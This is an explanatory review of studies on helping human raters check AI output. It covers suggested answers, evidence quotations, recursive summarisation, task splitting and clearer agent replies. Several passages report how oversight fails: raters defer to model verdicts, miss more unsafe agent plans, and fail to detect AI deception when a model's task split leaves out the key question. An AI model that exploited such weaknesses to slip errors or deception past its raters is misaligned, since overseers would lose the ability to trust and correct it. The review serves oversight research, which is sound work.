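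Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate on questions the model got wrong but did not significantly improve their accuracy overall. Their final accuracy was 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the others.

The second experiment gave people much more time. In it, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Before the research, they saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was again right 75 percent of the time. Half the freelancers also received a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

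People with the list were right 73 percent of the time, and people without it 74 percent. Specialists judged that only about 40 percent of the suggested points would lead a layperson in a useful direction. After doing their research, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A true detail in a wrong answer may have reassured people about the whole answer.

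Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73 percent. Two of them scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored 58 and 50 percent. The other six scored close to GPT-4's own score. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but the pattern suggests that seeing the answer first helps weak researchers and holds back strong ones.

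### Suggested answers

More recent trials show the same trade-off with stronger models. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items. Raters judged, for example, whether an agent's plan was safe or whether a model was being deceptive. Some raters saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Others worked through smaller questions prepared by Google's Gemini. The table gives the accuracy of the majority view of three raters.

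| Items | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| All items, Sonnet's candidate answers | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All items, Gemini's smaller questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but raters with help corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. The study was observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the drop. Raters with help also missed more unsafe plans. In one dataset, unaided raters recognised 89.7 percent of unsafe plans, compared with 81.2 percent for raters given candidate answers and 84.9 percent for those given smaller questions.

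Offering alternatives did not solve the problem. When Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another on its list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 percent of the time in one dataset and 16 percent in another. The list was in random order and did not show which answer Sonnet ranked first, so raters were not just following its ranking. They may have found the rationale for the wrong answer more convincing.

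Unaided raters would have been more useful as a check. On 12.7 percent of all items, they were right and Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78 percent, compared with 65.3 percent for Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tried many ways to automate that choice, mostly using how confident the rater and the model were, but on average these methods did no better than the more accurate of the two alone.

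A model's suggestions can also give raters unwarranted confidence. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 people labelled text on subjective questions. Those who saw suggested labels worked no faster but felt more confident, and their labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers used these labels to score models, the scores rose sharply, so such labels are a poor test of an AI rater.

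### Evidence instead of a verdict

A tool can find evidence for the rater without offering a conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate and could search the web. More careful raters had supplied the gold labels.

The team also built an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. It ran 50 times on each sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed on the verdict. The fact-checker was right on 87.7 percent of sentences, compared with 75.1 percent for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right on only 60.5 percent, compared with 71.3 percent for a majority of unaided raters.

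Jain and colleagues focused on those 280 sentences. They divided raters into ten groups, one without help and nine that saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. Only search results with selected quotations significantly improved overall accuracy, to 73.3 percent for individual raters.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
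| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than without help |

Seeing the full explanation and verdict made raters trust the AI more both when it deserved trust and when it didn't, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Seeing only the evidence helped raters when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. A rater who reads a quotation still has to decide whether it supports the sentence, and may notice a lack of support that the AI missed. Showing two full analyses with opposite verdicts did not cause over-reliance, but it did not help either.

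The most accurate method accepted the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and otherwise used the majority view of raters who saw the evidence. Its accuracy was 91.3 percent, compared with 89.3 percent when the raters were unaided. Some of that two-point gain may come from practice, because the ratings with evidence were collected later from the same pool of raters.

In a third round, individual raters without help were 82.7 percent accurate on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1 percent in the first round. This improvement is larger than the one Hata and colleagues saw in crowdworkers who described images, though part of it may have come from less accurate raters leaving the pool. Showing raters the evidence no longer made a significant difference to their accuracy, and showing them the full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Quotations may therefore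 help most when raters are new to a task and slow at finding sources.

This test used single sentences, so it provides little evidence about raters who have to follow an argument through a long report. A quotation also doesn't help someone who can't interpret it, such as a layperson shown the drug trial's confidence interval.

### Splitting a long text into parts

When a text is too long for a rater to read, a developer can split the checking into smaller steps. In recursive summarisation, a model summarises each section of a book, then summarises those summaries, and so on until one is left. A rater can judge each step by reading a few pages, so nobody has to read the whole book to check the final summary.

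The weakness is that errors can pass upwards. If a chapter summary names the wrong murderer, the book summary may repeat the name. A rater who checks the book summary against the chapter summaries will find a match and approve it. This is an access limit, because the sentence that would expose the mistake is in a chapter the rater never sees.

Small error rates add up. If a book has 20 chapters and each chapter summary has a 95 percent chance of being free of serious errors, there is only about a 36 percent chance that all 20 are. If raters catch and correct half of the errors, that rises to about 60 percent. The final summary will leave out many details, including some of the errors, but it may also leave out a clue in chapter 2 that matters only because of something in chapter 19.

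*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) cites the recursive summarisation of books as an early success in dividing up work, and tests a newer way of doing it. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini split each question into an average of nine parts and answered them. It passed the parts where its confidence was lowest to crowdworkers, then combined all the answers. The test used 191 questions where the model had low confidence in its overall answer.

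With splitting, accuracy on QuALITY questions was 25 points higher than when people answered unaided. This gain is almost no evidence about whether splitting helps people understand long texts, because the model did nearly all of the reading. Only 0.5 percent of the parts went to a person, and the trial included at most about 30 QuALITY questions, so people probably answered one or two parts in total.

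Splitting a task into smaller questions did not help people detect deception in any of three datasets. In some cases, the model split up the topic of a conversation, such as gardening, and included no question about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell by 41.7 points, though this was measured on very few questions. A rater who answers only the smaller questions can't easily notice that the most important one is missing.

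A different problem with the smaller questions in Shi and colleagues' trial was that Gemini filled in the answers it was confident about. In one dataset on cultural knowledge, it filled in 96 percent of the parts. Raters could edit these answers, but most sessions had no blanks left for them to work out, so they mostly reviewed the model's conclusions.

### Making the output easier to read

Raters would need less help if models wrote more clearly. One idea is to train a model to write for a weaker reader. In a prover-verifier game, which *Confirmation bias* lists among proposed oversight methods, one model writes solutions and a weaker model learns to check them. The hope is that the first model learns to set out its steps so that people can check them too, though people may have trouble with different steps than a small model does.

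Current models often fail at the more basic task of writing a usable reply. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, studied the messages that AI agents send after doing research or business tasks. An agent may run dozens of searches and experiments, but the person who asked for the work sees only its reply. In one example, Claude Opus 5 cited papers as "R07" and "R09", labels it had encountered during its work but the reader had never seen.

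Five people with research backgrounds labelled 300 replies as readable or failed. They saw only what the person who requested the work would have seen. They spent a median of 85 seconds on replies that most of them labelled as failed and 50 seconds on the rest. The team then built an AI reader that lists the questions a person would need answered to understand a reply, then looks for the answers in the reply and in earlier messages and files the person has seen. Its chance-corrected agreement with the majority label was 0.60, close to the five people's agreement with one another.

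By this measure, 258 of 480 replies (54 percent) from eight models failed. The failure rate ranged from 30 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 82 percent for Claude Opus 5. It was 70 percent for replies that followed three or more rounds of tool use, which report the most work.

In 222 of the 258 failed replies, the reader lacked information needed to interpret some part of the text. For example, even a skilled reader with unlimited time could not work out from the reply what "R07" refers to. This is closer to a limit on access than on comprehension, though it may feel like poor comprehension to the reader.

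Listing specific requirements for the agent's reply lowered the failure rate from 52 to 43 percent and reduced factual errors and omissions. Having a second model rewrite the reply to meet the same requirements lowered the failure rate to 36 percent, and people confirmed the improvement in blind comparisons. Telling the agent that its reader had not seen its work did not help.

Jiang and colleagues did not test whether clearer replies led to better ratings. Readers can question a claim more easily when they understand it, but clear prose can also make a false claim more convincing. Rewriting can also introduce errors, as earlier research on text simplification found. For example, a second model might turn "the trial did not establish an effect" into "the drug had no effect", which is easier to read but misstates the result.

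### How the kinds of help compare

The strongest evidence supports showing raters quotations and search results. The study by Jain and colleagues used gold labels and separate groups, and it directly tested what happens when the AI is wrong. In the debate experiments with QuALITY, quoted snippets also raised judges' accuracy, while the arguments added no clear further benefit. This kind of help reduces the searching raters have to do, so it can improve their grasp of the facts while leaving the judgment to them. However, the gain was modest and did not last as raters became more skilled.

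Critiques help people find more flaws in summaries and code, but there is little evidence that they help raters choose the better of two outputs, which is what most RLHF data records. A critique can improve a rater's understanding when it explains an error in a way the rater can verify, for example by explaining what the drug trial's confidence interval means. A rater who can't follow the explanation has to trust it, so the critique replaces their own judgment.

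Rewriting is the tool most directly meant to help raters understand what they read. There is good evidence that it makes agents' replies easier to follow, but none yet that it makes ratings more accurate. The evidence for conversation is weaker because the results conflict, and in the larger and more recent experiments people did no better than if they had copied the model's answers. Splitting has the least support as an aid to human reading, since the model did most of the work in the recent trials.

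The evidence on suggested answers and explained verdicts is fairly consistent and mostly unfavorable. Raters tend to defer to these aids instead of using their own judgment, so they correct fewer of the model's mistakes. Accuracy may still rise if the model is better than the rater, but a developer could get that benefit more cheaply by using the model's ratings directly.

None of these trials trained a chatbot on the assisted ratings to see whether it improved. McAleese and colleagues considered such a test too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models. They warned that this assumption could fail if critics remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones. For example, raters who all use the same critic may repeat its mistakes.
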